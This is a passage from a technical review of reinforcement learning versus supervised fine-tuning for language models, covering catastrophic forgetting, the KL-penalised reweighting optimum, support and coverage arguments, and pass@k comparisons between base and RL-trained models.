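The amount of data matters too, because RL may process many more answers than a typical SFT dataset contains. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang et al., 2026) compared the methods on Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models. SFT generalised much better when given as many correct rollouts as RL, and as well as RL when the total number of rollouts, including failed attempts, was matched. SFT also worked much better on a carefully mixed dataset than on answers from a larger model alone, and it outperformed RL when the better mixture was combined with more data.

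This conflicts with Chaudhry's finding that GRPO kept a large lead over RFT when both methods had the same number of rollouts. The number and variety of prompts may explain the difference. Chaudhry used at most 100 training problems, so RFT trained on many answers to the same few problems.

RL automatically produces varied answers close to what the model would already write, and SFT can get much of the same benefit if someone builds a dataset of such answers. The evidence fits this narrower claim better than the general rule that SFT memorises and RL generalises, which it no longer supports.

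### Forgetting earlier abilities

A model can generalise well from new training data and still lose old skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science questions and the use of software tools, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, common sense and coding. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between new and old skills.

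As RL improved a model on its new task, the model's scores on the old benchmarks stayed almost unchanged, even without a KL penalty to keep it close to the original model. SFT could reach similar accuracy on the new task, but scores on the old benchmarks fell sharply, especially after maths training.

The proposed explanation is that a task usually has many acceptable answers, and RL trains the model toward those it already tends to give. Suppose the base model gives correct answers 25% of the time, and the demonstrator's exact answer 1% of the time. A policy that drops all the wrong answers and keeps the correct ones in their original proportions has a KL divergence from the base model of ln(1/0.25), or about 1.4 nats. A policy that always gives the demonstrator's answer is also always correct, but its divergence is ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6 nats, more than three times as large. Shenfeld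 and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, policy-gradient training converges to the fully correct policy with the smallest KL divergence from its starting point.

One experiment tested whether forgetting depends on how far training moves a model from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence. A small network was trained to label images of digits as even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image. SFT trained the network on an arbitrary choice of correct labels, while RL let it settle on any of them. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much of its earlier ability to classify clothes the network lost. In the language models, such a curve explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

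The model forgot even less after SFT than after RL when the researchers chose correct labels that required the smallest change to the model. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model also matched RL's trade-off between learning and forgetting. RL's advantage in these experiments therefore came from the answers it led the model to give, and SFT could teach the same answers through demonstrations.

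*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that GRPO forgot less than SFT, but KL divergence was a weaker predictor there, with a correlation of only 0.52 with lost performance. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that RL preserved more of the internal connections behind a model's earlier abilities, but learned the new task more slowly than SFT. Some of RL's apparent advantage in preserving earlier abilities may therefore come with slower learning.

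A model can lose old skills during RL, as InstructGPT did during RLHF. *RL Forgets!* (2026) derives an upper bound on how much reward a policy can lose on an earlier task. For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is √(HD/2), where H is the answer's length in tokens and D is the average KL divergence per token on that task. For a 500-token answer, a divergence of only 0.001 per token still allows a loss of up to 0.5.

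SFT can also retain more if its data includes old tasks. In the simplified model of *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), SFT on new examples alone eventually removes the old behaviour, but if 10% of the examples are old, the old behaviour keeps 10% of the probability.

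## Reinforcement learning as reweighting of the base model's outputs

RL tends to keep a policy close to the model it started from, which helps preserve old skills. This closeness is also the basis of the main argument that RL does not create new abilities. On this view, RL only reweights answers, changing the relative probabilities of those the base model could already produce. This is exactly true for one idealised kind of RL, for which a formula gives the new probability of every answer.

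### The optimum with a KL penalty

Consider a single prompt. Let π₀(y) be the base model's probability of answer y, and r(y) the answer's reward. RL with a KL penalty looks for the policy q that maximises

$$\sum_y q(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y q(y)\ln\frac{q(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The solution is

$$q^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r(y) = β ln(q*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z. Putting this into the objective cancels π₀ and leaves

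$$\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*).$$

The first term does not depend on q. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when q equals q*, so q* is the best policy.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers with base probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. Only the last is correct and earns a reward of 1. At β = 0.2, the formula multiplies the correct answer's probability by e⁵, or about 148, so the three weights become 0.60, 0.39 and 1.48. Dividing by their sum gives new probabilities of 0.24, 0.16 and 0.60. At β = 0.1, the factor is 22,026 and the correct answer's probability rises to about 0.995.

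The next table shows what happens to correct answers that start out rarer.

| β | Factor e^(1/β) | Starts at 1 in 100 | Starts at 1 in 1,000 | Starts at 1 in a billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 6.9% | 0.73% | 1 in 135 million |
| 0.2 | 148 | 60% | 12.9% | 1 in 6.7 million |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.6% | 95.7% | 1 in 45,000 |
| 0.05 | 485 million | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 33% |

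At β = 0.1, the one-in-a-billion answer reaches a probability of only about 0.00002. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Z is at least 1, so no answer's probability can grow by more than the factor in the second column. The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward. In the Tülu 3 experiments, a correct answer earned 10 points, so a β of 1 there would have the same optimum as a β of 0.1 here.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, use the same formula to explain why a model's behaviour can seem to change suddenly during RL. For any two answers a and b,

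$$\ln\frac{q^*(a)}{q^*(b)}=\ln\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}+\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}.$$

In the example, the correct answer starts out 60 times less probable than the most common wrong one. It becomes the most common answer once 1/β exceeds ln 60 (about 4.1), or equivalently once β falls below about 0.24. A small change in β around that point changes which answer the model gives most often.

### Why a rare answer may stay rare

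The formula describes where training would end if it found the exact optimum. Three separate obstacles can keep a rare answer from becoming common.

An answer with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero, because multiplying zero by any factor gives zero.

An answer with a small positive probability may never come up during training. If the policy solves a prompt once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 answers contains at least one success with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or about 1.6%. On average, it would take about 63 groups to get a correct answer. At a success rate of one in a billion, it would take over 60 million.

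A group without a success gives GRPO no gradient, like any group whose rewards are all the same. This obstacle comes from the algorithm, because failed answers do carry some information. With a fixed baseline of 0.5, for example, each failed answer would have an advantage of −0.5, and the update would move probability towards all the other answers. That would not help much if the correct answer were very rare. If wrong answers with a combined probability of 90% were eliminated and the rest kept their proportions, each remaining answer would become ten times as probable, so a one-in-a-billion answer would rise only to one in 100 million.

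When only one answer in a group of 16 succeeds, its advantage is √15, or about 3.9, and each failure's advantage is about −0.26. The update makes another success more likely, which makes further updates more frequent. Accuracy on a hard prompt can therefore stay flat for a long time and then rise quickly.

The weakness of the signal is not only a matter of luck in sampling. If p is the policy's probability of answering correctly, then

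$$\nabla p = p\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\ln\pi(y)\;\big|\;y\text{ correct}\big].$$

The plain policy gradient shrinks in proportion to p, even when averaged over infinitely many samples. SFT on a correct answer uses ∇ln π(y) without scaling it by p, however improbable the answer is.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports experiments that fit this account. With a sparse reward, which gives no credit for partial success, RL failed to teach behaviour to which the base model gave almost no probability. A reward with partial credit could let RL learn from some groups in which every answer is wrong, because those answers may still earn different scores.

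### The support theorem in *The Invisible Leash?*

A model's support is the set of answers to which it gives a probability above zero. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, prove that RLVR cannot add a correct answer to it. Their theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The base model gives the missing answer a probability of exactly zero.
- Every update uses answers sampled from the current policy.
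- An update does not change the probability of an answer that was not sampled.

The proof is by induction. The initial policy cannot sample the missing answer, so the first update leaves the answer's probability at zero. The same reasoning applies to each later update.

The conclusion follows from the assumptions, but ordinary language models do not satisfy them. A language model computes a score z for each token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function,

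$$\pi(v)=\frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}}.$$

An exponential is always positive, so every token has a nonzero probability at every step, and so does every sequence of tokens. The strict limit therefore never constrains the model itself, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge.

However, the sampling program can reduce a token's probability to exactly zero. Wu and colleagues evaluated their models with top-p sampling at 0.95, which at each step keeps the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability and discards the rest. An answer that needs a discarded token will never appear. If a developer trains with such a setting, the policy cannot sample that answer until some other update raises the token's probability.

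### Effective support

The strict version does not apply, so the argument has to rely on effective support, meaning the answers a model produces within a realistic number of samples. Wu and colleagues define effective support as the set of correct answers whose probability is above a small threshold ε.

Taken literally, this definition excludes almost every long solution. If a model gives each token of a 500-token solution a probability of 0.9, the whole solution has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²³, even though the model may solve the problem every time in slightly different words. The useful quantity is the total probability of all correct answers to a question. *The Invisible Leash?* effectively measures this in its experiments, which count a question as within reach if at least one sampled answer passes the check.

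Failing to find a correct answer only puts an upper limit on its probability. If n independent samples all fail, then with 95% confidence the success probability is below

$$1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

With the 8,192 samples per question that Wu and colleagues used on many tests, the limit is about 0.037%, or one in 2,700. A model that solves a question once in 10,000 attempts would have about a 44% chance of failing all 8,192 attempts and appearing unable to solve it.

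Training often samples far fewer answers per prompt than such a test. If each prompt comes up ten times, with 16 answers each time, a solution with a probability of one in a thousand has about a 15% chance of appearing at all, compared with 99.97% in a test with 8,192 samples. A large test could therefore find a solution in the base model that never appears during training, so RL cannot reinforce it.

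### Reweighting should not make correct answers harder to find

With a right-or-wrong reward, the exact formula multiplies every correct answer's probability by the same factor. Rare correct solutions gain as much, proportionally, as common ones. The probability of answering correctly rises from p to

$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}},$$

which is larger than p whenever p is between 0 and 1. Pass@k is 1 − (1 − p′)ᵏ, so it rises too, for every k.

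Reweighting can raise the entropy of the answers, which measures their variety. In the three-answer example, entropy rises from 0.72 to 0.94 nats at β = 0.2, because the model goes from two common answers to three. Wu and colleagues argue in an appendix that reweighting always lowers entropy, and that this typically lowers pass@k when k is large. Their proof that entropy falls treats the fall as equal to the KL divergence from the base model, but the two are not equal in general.

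They did find that after RLVR, the questions the model could no longer solve outnumbered those it could newly solve. If exact reweighting cannot lower pass@k, these losses must come from the ways real training departs from the formula. One likely cause is that each update uses few samples, so it favours the correct solutions that happen to be sampled. Another is that an update on one prompt can change the answers to a different prompt.

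### Updates that affect unsampled answers

The theorem's assumption that unsampled answers do not move would hold for a policy that stored a separate probability for every answer to every prompt. A neural network uses the same weights for all of them. If training makes a small update with learning rate η on answer y to prompt x, which has advantage A, the effect on another answer y′ to another prompt x′ is approximately

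$$\Delta\ln\pi(y'\mid x')\approx\eta\,A\;\nabla\ln\pi(y'\mid x')\cdot\nabla\ln\pi(y\mid x).$$

The dot product compares the directions in which the weights would move to make each answer more probable. If the directions are similar, reinforcing y also raises the probability of y′, even if the policy has never sampled y′.

For example, suppose a hard problem requires three skills, and the model applies each one correctly 10% of the time, independently of the others. It solves the problem once in a thousand attempts on average, so most groups of 16 contain no success. Easier prompts that need only one of the skills have a 10% success rate, so about 81% of groups of 16 contain at least one correct answer. If RL on the easy prompts raises each skill to 90%, the success rate on the hard problem rises to 0.9³, or about 73%, without any training on it.

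Wu and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the questions that only the RL-trained model solved. On tasks such as colouring a graph, the base model may get individual steps right but rarely combine them into a complete solution, and rewarding complete solutions may make it combine them more reliably. They also suggest that RL may teach the model to present an otherwise useful answer in the form the verifier expects. They did not test either explanation.

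The calculation assumes that a skill learned on easy prompts carries over fully to the hard one, which may not happen. The dot product can also be negative, and then reinforcing one answer makes a good answer to another prompt less probable. Shared weights therefore undermine the claim that RL cannot raise the probability of unsampled answers, but they do not guarantee that the correct answers will become more probable.

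### Resetting the reference model

A KL penalty limits movement only as long as the reference model stays the same. If training reaches the optimum, makes the new policy the reference model and starts again, the base probability gets multiplied by e^(r/β) a second time. After m rounds, the policy is

$$q_m(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{m\,r(y)/\beta},$$

which is the same as one round with a penalty of β/m. At β = 0.1, the one-in-a-billion answer would rise to one in 45,000 after the first round, 33% after the second and over 99.9% after the third. ProRL, a training method that Wu and colleagues studied, resets its reference model periodically. Other developers omit the penalty altogether, which removes this limit from the start.

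The final policy is still a reweighted version of the base model, so we can infer little from the term "reweighting" alone about how much a model can change. Repeated rounds also don't solve the sampling problem, because the first round can reach its optimum only if training samples the one-in-a-billion answer or raises its probability indirectly. For very rare answers, sampling usually limits training more than the penalty does.

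### Coverage and the cost of sampling

The base model's coverage of a task is how much probability it gives to good answers. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, connect coverage to the number of samples that best-of-n needs. Let π_T be a target policy that does the task well. They define

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi_T\,\|\,\pi_0)=\Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi_T}\!\left[\frac{\pi_T(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\ge N\right].$$

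Cov_N is the share of the target policy's answers that are at least N times less probable under the base model than under the target policy. A lower value means better coverage. For a right-or-wrong reward, Chen and colleagues prove that best-of-n with a number of samples proportional to N falls short of the target policy's success rate by Cov_N, up to constant factors. Good coverage is therefore necessary and sufficient for best-of-n to work.

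Suppose the base model answers correctly one time in 10 on 80% of prompts, one time in 1,000 on another 15%, and one time in a billion on the last 5%. Suppose also that the target policy gives only correct answers and keeps their relative probabilities the same as in the base model. Each correct answer is then 10, 1,000 or a billion times as probable as under the base model, depending on the prompt.

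| N | Cov_N | Prompts that best-of-N fails to solve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 20% | 34.6% |
| 100 | 20% | 18.6% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 5.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 5% | 5.0% |

Increasing the samples from 100 to 10,000 solves almost all of the medium prompts, but another hundredfold increase solves almost no additional prompts, because those that remain would need about a billion samples each.

Coverage comes from pre-training, and a general bound connects it to the pre-training loss. If K is the KL divergence of the model from the distribution of its training data, then Cov_N relative to that distribution is at most K / ln(N/e) for N of at least e. For this bound to guarantee that Cov_N is at most ε, the number of samples N must be roughly e^(K/ε). With K = 5 nats and ε = 0.1, that is e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹ samples. K for a whole answer generally grows with the answer's length, so the guarantee becomes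 useless for long answers.

Actual coverage can be much better than the bound suggests. When Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task, the KL divergence grew in proportion to answer length, but coverage did not get worse. They prove that next-token prediction can achieve good coverage faster than it achieves a low loss, provided the model class contains the true data distribution. In another experiment, the KL divergence kept falling during training while coverage sometimes got worse. Kang and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuned models, whose test scores kept rising with more SFT while their results after RL did not.

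A model can cover the training data well on average and still miss a particular rare skill. If one document in 1,000 shows a skill and a sample of 100 documents contains none of them, a simple model that copies the observed frequencies gives the skill zero probability. The model misses only 0.1% of the data distribution, however large N is, but it has no coverage on a task that requires the skill.

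The proof about sampling applies to best-of-n, which does not change the model's weights. For GRPO, Chen and colleagues claim only that researchers think some form of coverage is necessary. The theory therefore does not rule out indirect improvement through shared weights.

The number of attempts needed also depends on when the verifier gives feedback. If a solution takes nine steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time, it needs a billion attempts on average when the verifier checks only the finished solution. If the verifier can check each step before the next begins, the model needs an average of 10 attempts per step, or 90 in total. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) studies the related question of how the base model affects how much computation exploration, the search for better answers, takes.

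### SFT as reweighting too

Reweighting is not specific to RL. Li and Liu describe both SFT and RL with an analogy to free energy, which in physics is a system's energy minus its temperature times its entropy. In their version, each answer has an energy E(y) that is low if the training signal favours it, and the ideal policy minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[E(y)]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

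For RL, the energy is the negative reward, which gives the same optimum as before. For SFT, Li and Liu work backwards and choose the energy that makes the demonstrators' distribution p_demo the optimum:

$$E_{\text{SFT}}(y)=-\beta\ln\frac{p_{\text{demo}}(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The same construction works for any target distribution, as long as the base model gives some probability to every answer the target can produce. Describing SFT as reweighting is therefore true by definition and sets no limit on what SFT can teach. Li and Liu note that SFT does not compute this energy in practice.

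In practice, the two methods differ in how they find the answers to reinforce. Suppose a demonstration contains an answer that the model gives a one-in-a-billion probability. The SFT loss on it is 20.7 nats, and the first update makes the answer more probable. RL would need about a billion samples to produce it once. If someone can write a good demonstration, SFT can therefore raise the probability of answers that RL would almost never sample.

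Li and Liu propose replacing the contrast between SFT and RL with one between capability elicitation and capability creation. They define a model's accessible support as the behaviour it can practically produce within a finite budget. Training elicits a capability if it makes behaviour within that support more reliable, and creates one if it extends the support. Elicitation includes raising the probability of behaviour that the base model already produces in ordinary use, or that appears only when it makes many attempts. Other behaviour lies behind a barrier, such as a series of improbable intermediate steps, and reaching it may require search or tools. The reweighting account does not apply to behaviour to which the base model assigns zero probability.

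Under this definition, an RL run that teaches a model to reliably produce a solution it previously produced about once in a hundred attempts counts as elicitation, even if test scores rise a lot. SFT on solutions found by a search program might count as creation.

The distinction between elicitation and creation depends on the sampling budget, and Li and Liu do not offer a unique way to measure accessible support. A solution with a probability of one in a thousand is unlikely to appear in 16 samples but very likely to appear in 10,000, so the same training run could count as creation under the first budget and elicitation under the second. The boundary can also move during training. RL on easy prompts may enable the policy to solve some harder ones, and training on those may enable it to solve still harder ones. Each stage would then be elicitation relative to the model at its start, but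 the whole sequence could produce solutions that the original base model would not have produced in any practical number of samples.

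## Whether the base model already solves what the trained model solves

In January 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model that made RLVR prominent. The company trained DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pre-trained model with 671 billion parameters, using GRPO without any SFT first. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the response followed the required format. DeepSeek reported that average accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model's answers grew longer during training, and they were often hard to read and sometimes mixed languages.

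This training used no demonstrations, so the whole gain came from RL. Researchers let the base model try each problem many times to find out whether it could occasionally solve the problems it usually failed.

### Pass@k and how two curves can cross

If a model solves a problem with probability p, its pass@k on that problem (the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts) is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and a benchmark score is the average over problems. Since p is unknown, researchers sample n answers, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones and compute

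$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k}=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples, drawn from the n, that contain no correct answer. If one of four samples is correct, three of the six possible pairs contain it, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.5. Substituting c/n = 0.25 for p in 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ would give 0.44. That shortcut underestimates pass@k on average, while the counting formula is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average.

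A model can improve at k = 1 and get worse at large k. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and after RL it solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second.

| k | Base model | After RL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.999 | 0.50 |

Accuracy has more than quadrupled, but the trained model can solve only one of the two problems, no matter how many attempts it makes. The base model overtakes it at k = 7 attempts.

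### The base model overtakes the trained one

*DeepSeekMath* had reported that RL raised accuracy but not the share of questions its fine-tuned model could solve at least once in many attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared many more models before and after RLVR.

| Task | Starting models | RL-trained versions |
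| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B and 32B), Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | SimpleRL-Zoo, Oat-Zero, DAPO |
| Coding | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | CodeR1, DeepCoder |
| Questions about images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | trained by the researchers |

The starting models for mathematics had no SFT, but the two for coding did, because RL on purely pre-trained models tends to be unstable for coding. The researchers gave both models in each pair the same prompt, without worked examples, and sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. They drew up to 128 answers per problem on most maths benchmarks and 1,024 on small, hard ones such as AIME. Most answers had a limit of 16,384 tokens.

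In all three areas, the trained models were ahead at k = 1, and the starting models caught up as k grew, usually within tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a set of science and maths questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead of the trained model at k = 128. On AIME, the Oat-Zero and DAPO models were nearly 30% ahead of their base models at k = 1, but the base models overtook them at larger k.

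The researchers also ran RL themselves, training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH and testing it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
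| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems but by only 3.2 points on the test problems, where pass@256 fell by 4.4 points. This later training mostly made the model more reliable on problems it had already practised. By the end, the trained model solved about 43 fewer test problems than the base model did, given 256 attempts at each.

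Five other RL algorithms gave similar results. To compare them, Yue and colleagues subtracted each trained model's pass@1 from the base model's pass@256. On the test problems, the difference was between 41 and 45 points for all six. They treat this gap as room for better algorithms, though it isn't clear that any algorithm could close it completely. Pass@256 counts a problem as solved if at least one of 256 answers is right, so to match it in a single attempt, a trained model would have to almost always give answers that the base model gave very rarely.

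RL does not always lower pass@256. In the same comparison, three of the six algorithms slightly exceeded the base model on the test problems, and all six did on MATH500, a set of 500 easier competition problems.

### Looking for the trained model's solutions in the base model

Pass@k measures how many problems a model solves, but not which ones. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once and the RL-trained model solved 19, all of which were among the 23. In a block of about 50 coding problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had not solved.

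Yue and colleagues then tested whether the base model could have written the trained model's solutions. They measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token and is low when a model assigns a text high probability. For two AIME problems, they sampled 16 answers from each model. The trained model's answers had about the same perplexity under the base model as the base model's most probable answers.

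The test covers only two problems, and perplexity averages over tokens, so it can hide the few that matter. Suppose the base model gives 495 tokens of a solution a probability of 0.9 each and five decisive tokens a probability of 0.001 each. The perplexity is 1.19, compared with 1.11 if all 500 tokens had a probability of 0.9. Yet the base model would choose all five decisive tokens only about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. The test therefore shows that the base model gives the tokens in the trained model's answers a high probability on average, but not that it would produce those answers itself.

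The researchers also checked solutions by hand, since a model can reach the right answer by luck. They selected problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts and looked for at least one solution with valid reasoning.

| Benchmark | Base model | RL-trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 24 of 25 problems | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024, after removing easily guessed problems | 5 of 6, plus one unclear case | 4 of 6 |
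| Image questions | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

They concluded that RLVR helps a model find solutions more efficiently, but that the base model still limits its reasoning. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, raised pass@k at every k they tested.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 64% chance of solving a given problem at least once in 1,024 attempts. High scores at large k, the number of attempts per problem, may therefore reflect guessing, which would most help a base model whose attempts vary widely.

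*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposed a stricter measure, CoT-pass@k. A chain of thought (CoT) is the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. CoT-pass@k uses the same formula as pass@k, but c counts only responses in which both the reasoning and the final answer are correct.

The researchers applied CoT-pass@k to Qwen2.5-32B and the DAPO model trained from it. A smaller reasoning model with 8 billion parameters judged each solution several times, and the researchers checked some of its judgements on the hardest problems by hand. The base model caught up with the trained model on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found. But the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-pass@k for the 2024 and 2025 AIME, up to k = 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because that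 competition took place after the base model's training data ended.

On MATH-500 and AMC23, another maths competition set, the base model solved most problems with valid reasoning within a few attempts, so RL had little to add. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because Minerva has many physics questions with free-form answers, while the RL data contained only maths problems with whole-number answers.

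The result depends on the judge's accuracy. Occasionally accepting flawed solutions would mostly help the base model, which reached more right answers through flawed reasoning, so such errors would not explain the trained model's lead. Rejecting valid but untidy solutions would hurt the base model and could create a false lead. The starting models also overtook the trained ones in coding, and guessing cannot explain that result because a program that passes a full set of unit tests is very unlikely to be a lucky guess.

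Wen and colleagues also explain why a reward for the final answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose correct reasoning leads to the right answer with probability α and flawed reasoning does so with a lower probability β. If a share p_c of the model's answers contains correct reasoning, then in large groups GRPO gives them the average advantages

$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\;\text{ for correct reasoning,}\qquad -\frac{p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\;\text{ for flawed reasoning,}$$

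where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With α = 0.9, β = 0.2 and p_c = 0.3, these are about +1.00 and −0.43, so training favours correct reasoning even though the reward ignores it. But a flawed solution that happens to reach the right answer still gets a positive advantage. In their own training run, many right answers to easy questions still rested on flawed reasoning after 180 steps, when the model answered most of those questions correctly almost every time. The theorem also fits both sides of the dispute, because reweighting the base model's existing solutions would make correct reasoning more common too.

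Answer checking can also mark a base model's correct solution as wrong. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, counted a solution as correct if any boxed answer in it matched the known answer. This raised the base model's scores on every benchmark. Part of the usual gain from RL therefore comes from better presentation of answers the model could already reach.

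### Token limits and statistical noise

A solution that hits the length limit before giving an answer counts as wrong. Models that have not had RL often write longer or less disciplined solutions, so a tight limit can lower their scores more. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, measured this on the same 1,000 problems at each limit, using DeepScaleR-1.5B, which its developers trained by RL from a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

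| Token limit | Starting model's answers cut off | RL model's answers cut off | RL model's lead at k = 1 (points) | Lead at the largest k tested (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | +19.1 | +0.5 (k = 64) |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | +8.3 | −1.1 (k = 256) |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | +7.6 | −1.5 (k = 64) |

The RL model's lead in accuracy at an 8,000-token limit shrank by more than half when both models had enough tokens to finish their answers. The shorter limit also hid the point where the two models' curves cross.

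Yang also tested whether such crossings could be due to chance. Pass@k estimates at neighbouring values of k reuse the same answers, so separate error bars at each k cannot show that two curves cross. Yang therefore computed a confidence band for the whole curve at once and accepted a crossing only if the RL model was clearly ahead at some k and clearly behind at a larger one.

Four of the models that Yue and colleagues had tested, all from the SimpleRL-Zoo project, fell behind their base models at a k between 25 and 74. Only one, trained from Qwen2.5-7B, met the criterion, and it no longer met it after a correction for the number of tests.

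The other crossings may still be real. The losses at large k were about two points or less, and Yang estimates that a test with 1,000 problems and 256 answers each would often miss a loss of that size. For ProRL-1.5B at 16,000 tokens, such a test had a 21% chance of detecting one. Adding problems improves detection much more than adding answers per problem, because a few problems account for most of the difference at large k.

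### Larger models and longer training

For a cleaner comparison, Yang collected 1,060 competition problems that did not overlap with DeepScaleR's training data, set a limit of 32,768 tokens, and sampled 128 answers per problem. All four RL models started from models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

| RL-trained model | Lead at k = 1 (points) | Lead at k = 128 (points) | Where it first falls behind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
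| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | between k = 11 and 61 |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | between k = 12 and 63 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | no loss found |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | no clear loss |

The two smaller models fell behind their starting models within 128 attempts, but the two larger ones did not. Size may not be the reason, since the models also differed in their training data and methods. Still, the table shows that RLVR-trained models do not always fall behind within that many attempts.

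More training steps lowered pass@256 in Yue and colleagues' own run, though longer training might let RL find solutions that short runs miss. When they increased the number of answers per prompt from 8 to 32, pass@128 rose somewhat, but the base model still scored higher. ProRL, whose developers trained it for unusually long on varied tasks, also scored lower than its base model in Yang's test.

The models in these comparisons had at most 32 billion parameters, less than a twentieth of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's size. The difference may matter, because DeepSeek found that R1-Zero's training method did not work well on a 32-billion-parameter model. Wen and colleagues suggest that the smaller base model's reasoning was too unreliable for a right answer to be good evidence of sound reasoning, but they did not test this explanation.

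### Problems the base model fails hundreds of times

A base model that fails a problem 256 times might solve it with more attempts, and a trained model that has fallen behind the base model might also catch up again. Yue and colleagues point out that even random tokens would eventually form a correct solution, given an astronomical number of attempts. They therefore limit their claim to effective support, meaning the solutions a model can be expected to produce within a realistic number of samples.

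Yang extended the range to k = 4,096 with 3,000 new problems, but only for models trained from one small base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Under all four GRPO settings, the trained model fell behind the base model at around k = 200 and stayed behind as more answers were sampled. A model trained by SFT from the same base stayed ahead of the base model throughout.

A trained model can solve some problems that its base model did not, even when its pass@k is lower than the base model's. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RLVR and tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, mostly early on. However, the model stopped solving a larger number of problems that had been solvable before, so the total number of solvable problems fell. Wu and colleagues' support study had found the same imbalance in other models.

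Some of these apparent gains could be luck. A model that solves a problem in 0.2% of attempts has a 60% chance of failing it 256 times in a row, and then a 40% chance of solving it at least once in the next 256 attempts, even without training. The pass@k curve does not show how many of the gains are real, because it shows only the difference between gains and losses.

### Why training loses problems

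Another objection is that RL makes a model's answers less varied without removing any ability, so the right sampling settings would recover the lost solutions. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until the entropy of its output matched the base model's. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Adding a small KL penalty during training left accuracy about the same and greatly lowered pass@128.

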